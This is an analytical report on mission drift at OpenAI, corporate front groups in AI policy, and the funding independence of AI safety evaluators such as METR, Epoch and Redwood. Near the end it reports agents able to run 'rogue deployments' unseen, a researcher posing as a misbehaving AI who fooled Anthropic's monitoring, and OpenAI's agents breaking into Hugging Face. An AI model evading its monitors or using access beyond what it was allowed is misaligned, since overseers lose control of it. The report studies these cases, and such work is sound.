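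OpenAI's treatment of outsiders fits Selznick's account only in part. In April 2025, it named an advisory commission for its nonprofit that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta and the former head of a large California health foundation. It then needed the California Attorney General's approval to end the nonprofit's control, and a group of nonprofits and unions had just asked him to stop the plan. Goldman (2025) suggested in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the commission was partly meant to win support. If so, its members had the visible kind of role, since they advised on philanthropy and had no vote on the restructuring. Microsoft looks more like the TVA's farm allies, because it supplied what OpenAI needed and gained a say in how OpenAI's technology reached the market.

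The evidence on turnover is thinner. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. She left in 2024 after learning that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI. She also said the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's case and accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. People who leave unhappy are the most likely to sign such a brief. A better test would compare what new recruits and departing staff said about why they joined, but outsiders don't have those records. A good starting point would be 2019, when OpenAI began to offer recruits "startup-like equity".

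Merton's mechanism, in which an organization clings to old rules after they have stopped serving its goal, explains little here. OpenAI rewrote its rules whenever they got in the way of raising money.

### Did only the means change?

OpenAI replies that it always had the same goal and changed only how it paid for it. The evidence for this is strong for the years up to 2019. The $137 million it raised in donations was about 1.4% of the $10 billion it thought it needed. The emails discussing the shortfall date from 2017, long before the lawsuit. Musk accepted the argument too, writing to OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

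But OpenAI needed billions only because of how it chose to pursue the goal. In the July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI had to "Have the best AI results each year". A nonprofit that wanted AI to benefit humanity could instead have studied other developers' models or worked on safety methods for everyone to use, for far less money. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products required a great deal of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI could answer that a laboratory far behind the leaders would have little influence over how AGI arrives, and the trial did not settle that disagreement.

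The reply that money was only a means can be tested against OpenAI's later decisions. If it is true, OpenAI should have given up no more of the nonprofit's power than it had to. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to take the business out of the nonprofit's control, on the grounds that investors needed ordinary shares and a simpler structure. Ten months later, investors got ordinary shares and Microsoft supported the restructuring even though the nonprofit stayed in control, so ending its control had not been necessary. OpenAI may not have known that in 2024, since investors can ask for more than they will settle for. Even so, *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) credits civic leaders and the two attorneys general for the decision to keep the nonprofit in charge. Without them, OpenAI might well have given up a safeguard unnecessarily.

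The reply also assumes that the goal kept its meaning. In 2019, OpenAI hoped to put off commercial products until after safe AGI. By May 2025, Altman was describing ChatGPT's usefulness to the public as one of "the most direct fulfillments of our mission", and OpenAI had begun to call the mission a "continuous objective" rather than the building of a single system. This view is defensible, since over 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week by the end of 2024, most of them for free. But selling a product, once a way to fund the goal, had become part of it. OpenAI's mission statement is broad enough to cover both, so OpenAI could make the change without announcing a new goal.

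OpenAI's reply therefore explains the 2019 capped-profit company well but the 2024 plan much less well. The later record looks more like mission drift, though it would be an unusual case because OpenAI announced each structural change while maintaining that its purpose had stayed the same.

### Changing the goal in the open

Some organizations openly change their goal. The best-known case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes fundraising campaign. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity in 1938 to fight polio. In April 1955, researchers it had funded announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, which meant the foundation might have no disease left to fight. In 1958, it announced that it would turn to birth defects, arthritis and viral diseases.

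David Sills studied the foundation shortly before that decision. He interviewed volunteers in local chapters for *The Volunteers* (1957) and found that many already saw the foundation as more than a polio charity. They valued how it brought communities together and thought it could take on other problems. Sills concluded that the foundation would probably find a new goal and survive, which it did.

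Even an open change of purpose may serve the people who make it. The foundation could have closed in 1958, and Michels would have pointed out that its staff had jobs to protect. But anyone who donated the next year could know that the money was no longer mainly for polio.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit, spent many years on technical research into how to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. In late 2020, it told supporters that its main recent line of research had largely failed. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that such technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI would now prioritize policy work and public communication over it. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, said the new objective was to persuade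 the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Several of MIRI's remaining researchers left the same year.

MIRI could say, as OpenAI does, that its ultimate goal stayed the same and only the means changed, but MIRI admitted more about the change. It named the work it was giving lower priority, conceded that the work had not succeeded, and gave a reason that other researchers could dispute. To be as open in 2020, OpenAI would have had to say that it had planned to leave commercial products until after safe AGI, that investors would not wait that long, and that research would now have to share staff and chips with a business.

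## Finding undisclosed sponsors and front groups

OpenAI and MIRI announced the changes they made. A front group, however, may serve a hidden sponsor from the start. Checking whether its goals have changed would then fail to expose it, so a checker has to look for the sponsor.

Outside money alone is a poor clue that an organization is a front group. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) cites a survey in which nearly 90% of advocacy groups said they depended mainly on outside patrons.

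### Five questions

| Question | Where to look | Answer that suggests a front group |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | Incorporation papers, a political committee's registration, and the names of the people who signed them | The sponsor's lawyers or public relations firm set it up |
| Who pays? | Political committees' donor reports, and the tax returns of foundations that may have given to it | One sponsor supplies nearly all the money |
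| Who decides? | Board lists, bylaws, consultants' contracts, and members' accounts of how the group chooses its positions | Members lend their names and the sponsor chooses the policies |
| What did members and the public hear? | Recruitment emails, flyers, press releases and archived copies of the website | An account of the group's origins that leaves out the sponsor |
| Has it ever opposed its sponsor? | Testimony, comments to regulators, and positions on bills that would cost the sponsor money | Never, even when the people it claims to represent would have gained |

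The first three questions measure how much control a sponsor has. An open trade association would answer them much as a front group would, and only the fourth distinguishes the two.

The last question helps when the documents are missing. But a new group may not have had a reason to disagree with its sponsor yet, and some donors and groups sincerely agree about everything.

It also matters whether a sponsor pays for the whole organization or just gives it a grant. A research institute that hides one of its 20 grants has misled people about that grant, but without that donor it would still exist and would probably hold most of the same views.

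### How RJ Reynolds built a grassroots movement

Outsiders rarely see a sponsor's files. The tobacco industry is an exception, because legal settlements between the major US cigarette companies and 46 states made more than 40 million pages of internal documents public. Apollonio and Bero screened over 3,000 documents and used about 200, along with press coverage, to reconstruct the history of a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back.

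In early 1994, one federal agency announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug, and another proposed a rule on indoor air in workplaces that allow smoking. That October, a public relations firm proposed the coalition to the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds, which paid for it. In its literature, the coalition gave a different account of its origins, saying that civic groups all over the country were already forming in response to government waste and that the movement's strength was "at the grass-roots level".

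The coalition's first press release, in North Carolina, listed several tobacco growers' and wholesalers' groups as members. By early 1995, they had been replaced by a national list of 39 organizations, none of which had an obvious connection to tobacco. At least 18 of the 39 had received tobacco money, and three more had split off from groups that had received it.

The coalition campaigned against regulation in general, which let RJ Reynolds reach people who would have avoided a tobacco lobbyist. The company recruited a Florida state senator to speak at a rally with "no mention of tobacco" in the discussion. In March 1995 the coalition held rallies in 12 states. RJ Reynolds also wrote opinion articles that people from member organizations signed as their own. Where it could, it sent these allies instead of its own lobbyists to oppose cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions. By the start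 of 1996 the threat of regulation had receded, and the coalition had almost vanished from the company's documents.

Much of this was discoverable at the time. A previously unknown organization was paying for rallies and publicity, including at least one airplane trailing its logo, and its early press releases named tobacco groups. Apollonio and Bero found no sign that reporters or supporters of regulation had looked into it. A checker should save a new coalition's first membership list, because the organizers may later remove names from it.

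The documents are much better evidence of who ran the coalition than of what it achieved. Apollonio and Bero call it "an unqualified success" that helped to defeat both proposals, but the workplace proposal survived until 2001, years after the coalition had faded. They concede that its influence is uncertain without interviews with policymakers. It is also a single case, from an industry with unusually strong reasons to hide. The article discloses that an anti-smoking foundation paid for part of the research.

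### What a company can gain from a grant

A company that wants an independent voice on its side can fund an existing nonprofit instead of creating one. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens after large US companies make such donations. Federal agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them, so the researchers could see what each organization had told the regulator.

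The researchers started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500. Of these, 532 had charitable foundations, which must list their grants on their tax returns. The researchers matched those grants to comments that companies and nonprofits filed between 2003 and 2016, and found three patterns.

1. *Nonprofits commented on the same rules as their recent donors.* In any given year, the chance that a particular company and a particular nonprofit would comment on the same rule was only 0.175%. A grant in that year or the year before went with a rise of 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. The researchers compared each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting shared interest can't explain the rise. A stricter comparison, which also allowed for years when either side was unusually active, reduced it to 46%.
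2. *Their comments became more alike.* The researchers scored the similarity of two comments by the words they used, giving more weight to uncommon words. After a grant, a pair's comments were 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar than that pair's usual level.
3. *Regulators paid the company more attention.* When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment than to other companies' comments.

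The second effect is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weak, much weaker than for the first pattern. If grants made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 12.

One of the study's examples is a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to a children's dentistry association. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". That looks like a changed opinion, but Bertrand and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation for their results, in which a company funds groups that already agree with it on a particular rule so that they can speak up. The researchers doubt that companies could time their gifts so precisely, though they can't rule it out. Even if that explanation is right, a regulator who doesn't know about the grant may treat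 the company's and the group's comments as independent opinions.

Very few of these nonprofits would qualify as front groups, since most have their own purposes and many donors, but the study is still a reason to look for undisclosed grants. When an AI company and a nonprofit take the same position on a proposed rule, an investigator can search the tax returns of the company's foundation for a recent grant, then read what the nonprofit said about the subject before the money arrived. One match proves little, because the study measured averages over thousands of organizations. The lack of a match also proves little, because companies and their executives can give directly, and the study left out those gifts because the researchers could not trace them.

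### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

On April 1, 2026, the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the only funder of a California child safety coalition, and that some of the groups involved had not known this. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* and articles in other outlets repeated the findings. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) is the fullest retelling. It was published on the blog of a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks.

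#### From rivals to partners

The dispute began when Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, co-sponsored a bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology interests opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot initiative on the question, and OpenAI proposed a competing one.

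On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the act would require companies to check users' ages, ban targeted advertising, and prohibit companies from sharing children's data without a parent's consent. Common Sense Media (2026) named itself as the act's author. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the partnership greatly appealed to the company.

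The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political action committee that became the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Act, but Gizmodo noted that outsiders did not know how much of that had gone to the coalition.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other child safety groups thought the Act's protections were too weak. After Common Sense Media met some of the critics in February, the partners put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. They objected that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were then suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

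#### What the groups were able to see

OpenAI's name became harder to find as the campaign went on.

| When | What outsiders received or saw | What it told them about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Joint announcement of the ballot measure | OpenAI and Common Sense Media both support it |
| February | Emails to child safety groups, with a flyer | The emails called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI appeared only in the flyer's fine print, where the law required it |
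| March | Emails asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" | Nothing, and the fine print was gone |
| From March 17 | The coalition's homepage and membership page | Nothing |

The coalition listed 14 member organizations at its launch. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard about it when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but declined to call them outright lies. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out about OpenAI's role earlier and refused to join.

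The coalition's emails named the offices of some state assembly members as collaborators. Those members told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition, and one office did not know who belonged to it.

OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo before the article came out. The company has a reasonable defense of the ballot campaign. It had publicly announced its support for the Act, the February flyer carried the required notice, and the Act's author was an organization that had recently fought OpenAI.

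That defense doesn't cover the coalition. Someone who remembered the January announcement would have known that OpenAI supported the policy, but not that its lawyers had founded the group now asking for endorsements, or that OpenAI provided all of the group's funding. Even a local television report, as summarized in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described the company as "joining forces with a group", which suggests that the group already existed.

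#### Why it meets the definition

The coalition was a front group when it launched in March. OpenAI founded and funded it, but the coalition's emails and website presented it as a community effort without naming the company. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, looked at the website and told the Standard that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing", the faking of grassroots support.

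The evidence on the other two questions is weaker. Wilkins writes that OpenAI directed the coalition, which seems likely, but the published accounts do not describe how the coalition made decisions. There is no known example of the coalition opposing OpenAI, though it had been public for only two weeks when the story was published. Neither gap changes the verdict, because founding and paying for a group without clearly saying so is enough.

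Gizmodo and Zukas also suggest that Altman's leading role in World was a motive for OpenAI's campaign, since World sells age verification and could gain customers from a law requiring age checks. Neither article offers evidence that his role influenced the campaign. The lawsuits give OpenAI a more direct reason to care how California writes its rules.

A front group can promote a sensible policy. The Standard called the coalition's principles vague but fairly uncontroversial, and some of the groups that endorsed them might have done so even if the email had disclosed OpenAI's involvement. The email should have disclosed it so that the groups could consider it when deciding whether to endorse.

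Common Sense Media was not a front group. It had its own record, had backed a bill that OpenAI opposed, and disclosed its partnership with the company. But its name made the February emails more persuasive, and it would be worth knowing whether the organization approved their wording.

### Political groups with private donors

The national fight over AI regulation has produced groups that state their goals openly but disclose much less about their funders. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025, supports policies friendly to the AI industry. It has received more than $140 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It states its aim and has to report its donors, so it isn't a front group.

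Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, is a 501(c)(4) and doesn't have to name its donors. The connection between the two groups is public, so a reporter can find it within minutes. But a viewer who hears one of Build American AI's paid influencers praise American AI may take it for the influencer's own opinion unless the video discloses who paid for it. An unlabeled video would mislead viewers the way a front group does, even though Build American AI isn't one. A label reading "paid for by Build American AI" would fix most of that, but viewers still wouldn't know who the donors were.

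Public First Action, also a 501(c)(4), campaigns for the other side. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025 to support AI safeguards, transparency and limits on chip exports. Anthropic has announced that it gave the group $20 million, but most of the other donors are unknown. The group's goals and leaders are public, so on the public evidence it has undisclosed funders but is not a front group.

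Public First Action or Build American AI would look much more like the child safety coalition if a leaked budget showed that one unnamed donor paid for nearly everything or approved the group's positions. The missing names don't prove that a hidden sponsor controls either group, as critics sometimes claim, because many small donors who fear harassment could also want their names withheld.

Innovation Council Action belongs in the same category. It openly backs President Trump's AI agenda, but it is unclear who funds it. Open support for a politician doesn't by itself make a group a front for that politician, but it also doesn't show whether an AI company is paying for the group.

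When donors are hidden, the question about opposing a sponsor is the most useful of the five, because a checker can test a suspected sponsor without proving that it paid. For Public First Action, the checker could look for a safety rule that Anthropic resisted and see which side the group took. For Build American AI, the test would be which side it took if Congress considered a law that helped small AI companies at the expense of the network's largest donors. For Innovation Council Action, the test would be how it responded to a White House decision that hurt the AI industry.

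Both networks also use names that hide their focus on AI. Leading the Future works through "American Mission" in Republican primaries and "Think Big" in Democratic ones. The political committees aligned with Public First Action are called "Defending Our Values" and "Jobs and Democracy." A voter who sees one of these names at the end of an advertisement would not guess that its funders are involved in a dispute about AI. The names are a reason to look up the donor reports, but they don't make a committee that files those reports a front group.

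### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that it had paid mathematicians to write for testing AI models. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

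OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work, and some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

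Epoch withheld the name of a funder, but it was not a front group. It existed before its contract with OpenAI, had other donors, and did research unrelated to OpenAI. It has also published a result that a group under OpenAI's control would have had little reason to publish. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's claim was false, because the two tests used different versions of the model and of the problem set, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing power.

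The omission was still serious, and worse for an evaluator than it would have been for a campaign group. People could discount Public First Action's arguments because they knew what it wanted, but readers of the first FrontierMath paper did not know that a company whose models the benchmark would rank had paid for the questions and could see most of the answers. Researchers can protect themselves by asking, before contributing to a benchmark, who is paying, who will see the answers, and whether the contract allows the evaluator to disclose both.

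## Judging groups whose donors have a stake in AI companies

Donor dependence means relying on funders whose interests an organization's findings or positions could hurt, whether or not the funding is public. Epoch AI hid a funder, but most AI safety groups name theirs. Groups that name their funders can still be donor-dependent, because some of the field's largest donors invested in Anthropic.

### The charge of autumn 2026

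In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. His example of such an evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Critics soon began asking who pays METR. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, called for Congress to investigate what he named the "Anthropic Network". The argument has four premises:

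1. The main funders of AI safety own Anthropic shares, or expect gifts from people who do.
2. Evaluators and advocacy groups can't do without those funders.
3. Their dependence affects what they find and say.
4. They therefore serve Anthropic, either by going easy on its models or by spreading fears that lead to rules in its favor.

Conservative outlets made similar charges that week. Mizell's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (2026), in Fox News, covered the donor behind much of the money. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) made the case in the Washington Examiner. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) called METR Anthropic's favored evaluator and compared the field to the "censorship industry". Part of its evidence was that METR works with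 RAND, a research organization that gets over half its money from the US government, but this is a tie to the government rather than to Anthropic.

Meanwhile, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has sent many people into AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics see these attacks as a distraction from public concern about AI. The critics may be right about the motive, but a politically motivated accusation can still be accurate. Not all the accusers oppose regulation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, attacks METR's independence out of a desire for legally enforceable government oversight.

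### Who holds the shares

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through the foundation Good Ventures. It is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant, so both men bought shares.

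How much they hold now is less certain. According to Bass, the Anthropic stock that Moskovitz put into Good Ventures was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. That growth is plausible. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the same 15-fold rise would make it worth nearly $950 billion, close to Gyges's figure of a trillion dollars. But new investors dilute existing ones, so the value of a stake grows more slowly than the value of the company.

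Readers can check the figure against tax filings, because US private foundations have to report their investments. Good Ventures Foundation's Form 990-PF for the year to June 2023 is too early to help. The return for the year to June 2025 should show whether the foundation received the shares, and the next return should show what they were worth in June 2026. Readers could also use these returns to check Bass's further claim that Anthropic makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

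More such money is on its way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so. Berger presented the figure as a model's estimate for all causes, not only AI safety.

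The premise about shares is therefore broadly true, and the sums are large enough to matter. If Good Ventures holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, a report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost it $77 million. However, Moskovitz can't take money back from a charitable foundation for himself, so he would lose some of his capacity to give. That gives him a real interest in the share price, but a different one from that of a shareholder who hopes to get richer.

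### Who depends on the money

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount, so it is easy to calculate how much Epoch depends on Coefficient. Coefficient has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have given about $1.2 million, and everyone else on the list about $1 million. Coefficient therefore supplied around 96% of the listed money. Including Epoch's contract fees would lower that share somewhat, but Epoch could hardly replace Coefficient quickly.

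Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, also depends heavily on Coefficient. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from that donor. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Bass's argument starts with METR, but the charge fits METR less well. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, but it doesn't name Coefficient.

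METR has indirect links to donors with a stake in AI companies. Gyges writes that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND program funded by Coefficient, and suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof of that. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. If that total includes the $10 million, the RAND money makes up 14% of it. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, most of it a matching pledge. Schmidt Sciences, another of METR's named supporters, is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who also invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

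These sums show that a few early investors in Anthropic appear repeatedly among METR's donors, but they don't support Bass's statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR could settle how much these investors matter by publishing donation amounts, as Epoch does.

Bass also claims that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. But Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was making large grants years before Anthropic had a product. A collapse in Anthropic's shares would probably force Coefficient to cut its grants, but not to close.

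### What sponsorship does to medical research

Nobody has measured whether donors' shareholdings change the findings of AI safety groups. Medicine has the best evidence on a related question, because companies with a product to sell have paid for thousands of drug trials, and thousands more had other funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the health research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared the two kinds of trial.

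| What the review compared | Ratio, industry-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favoring the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoring the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

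A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 50% of independent studies favored a drug, the first ratio would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion.

The last two rows are the most useful for judging AI evaluators. Sponsored trials were no worse than others on the usual measures of quality, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues inferred that sponsors introduce a bias that standard quality checks miss. Companies can, for example, compare a new drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. So a careful methods section doesn't show that an evaluator's work is free of bias from its funding. A checker should compare the summary of a report with its data, find out who chose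 the tests, and ask whether the evaluator has withheld any finished reports.

The effect of a funder's stake may well be smaller here than in medicine. A drug company sells the product under test and often designs the trial, while Coefficient doesn't make AI models or run METR's tests, and Anthropic shares are only one of its interests. The ratios are also averages. Even in medicine, most favorable results from sponsored trials would have been favorable anyway, so a funder's stake is a reason to read a report closely but doesn't show that the report is wrong.

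A donor's beliefs can also influence research. Coefficient funds AI safety work because it thinks advanced AI may be very dangerous, and a researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to publish evidence that it isn't, even if Moskovitz had never bought shares in an AI company.

### Do the findings favor Anthropic?

METR has published results that AI companies would not welcome. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

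For the same study, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software "with modest effort". In Anthropic's favor, the report adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

These findings can't refute Bass, because his theory predicts both alarming and gentle reports. He argues that alarming reports help Anthropic by frightening people into regulation, and that gentle ones help it by making its models look safe.

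Comparing METR's findings across companies would distinguish between the explanations. If METR favored Anthropic, it should find worse problems at Anthropic's rivals when it looks equally hard. It has now run similar exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". The March exercise at Anthropic had found "several". Two exercises on different systems are weak evidence, but so far they show no favoritism. METR could improve the comparison by rating the severity of each flaw on a common scale and publishing how long each company took to fix it.

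Advocacy groups recommend rules instead of measuring models, so they need a different test. The useful cases are positions that would cost Anthropic money. For example, MIRI received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, and the worldwide stop it now seeks would end Anthropic's main line of work.

### Two replies from the funders' side

Defenders of the funders point out that the money came before Anthropic's success. Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic's first funding round. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, now Anthropic's main competitor, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. The funders could not have made these grants to raise the value of Anthropic shares, which did not yet exist.

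The funders' history shows why they took up AI safety, but people who start for honest reasons can still have a conflict of interest later. Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested in Anthropic before Coefficient first funded Epoch in 2022 and before METR became an independent organization in 2023. The grants have also grown along with Anthropic. Coefficient's $22.7 million grant to Epoch in October 2026 is nearly half of all it has given Epoch since 2022.

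The other reply is that grantees criticize Anthropic freely. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that received over $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement". The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It came out on November 18, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when bad publicity could do the most financial damage.

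That example disproves the broad claim that no group with this kind of funding can risk attacking Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about groups that depend on the money today, since the grant was four years old. The reply would be much stronger if Coefficient went on to renew its critics' grants at about the same rate as everyone else's.

Anyone who relies on the charge should also apply it to the other side, since the industry donors behind Leading the Future have a more direct interest in the outcome than a charitable foundation does.

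### METR's safeguards

METR has stricter rules on money than most evaluators. It takes no payment from AI companies. It once said it was open to donations from their employees, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The newer rule is a clear improvement, but as worded it stops an Anthropic engineer from giving METR $100 while letting the man who led Anthropic's first funding round give hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also doesn't mention former employees who kept their shares. METR could close both gaps by refusing or capping gifts from anyone with a large holding in a company it assesses.

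METR accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. METR needs to run the models to test them, so it can't simply refuse. But a foundation or government could pay for the tokens at the normal price, and METR could at least publish the value of the tokens it receives.

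METR promises in its conflict policy to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. In a report that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a building it shares with some of them. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges notes that METR thanked Karnofsky by name in its early work and that several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient.

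Gyges thinks a financial auditor with similar ties would have to step aside. This objection seems to me harder to answer than the one about share prices, because an evaluator may find it easier to upset a distant foundation than a friend. Disclosure makes readers aware of the tie, but keeping people with close personal ties off a review would remove the conflict from that review.

METR also depends on access that Anthropic can end whenever it likes, and no law would require Anthropic to restore it. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees, too few to watch a company with thousands. Neither weakness has anything to do with donors.

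### Epoch, Redwood and SaferAI

Unlike METR, Epoch AI accepts work from AI companies. It lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. Before agreeing to a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It has also committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access, which it failed to do for FrontierMath. Having several competing clients gives it some protection, because a benchmark that favored one would annoy the others.

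Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says the gains would help it do more when its work matters most, which seems to mean if AI advances quickly. That reasoning is sensible for an endowment, but the investments give an organization that measures AI progress a financial interest in that progress. An index fund that excludes AI companies would avoid the problem.

When Redwood investigated OpenAI, its largest known funder had a stake in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Any pressure from that stake would have been to treat OpenAI harshly. In an investigation of Anthropic, it would be to go easy on the company, so a reader can't discount all of Redwood's work by the same amount.

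SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how well developers manage risk, avoids one kind of dependence by working from published policies, which it can do without any company's permission. In October 2024, it lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because it thought the second version of the Responsible Scaling Policy was a step backward. This method limits SaferAI to judging what a company has written down, whereas METR can sometimes judge what happens inside the company.

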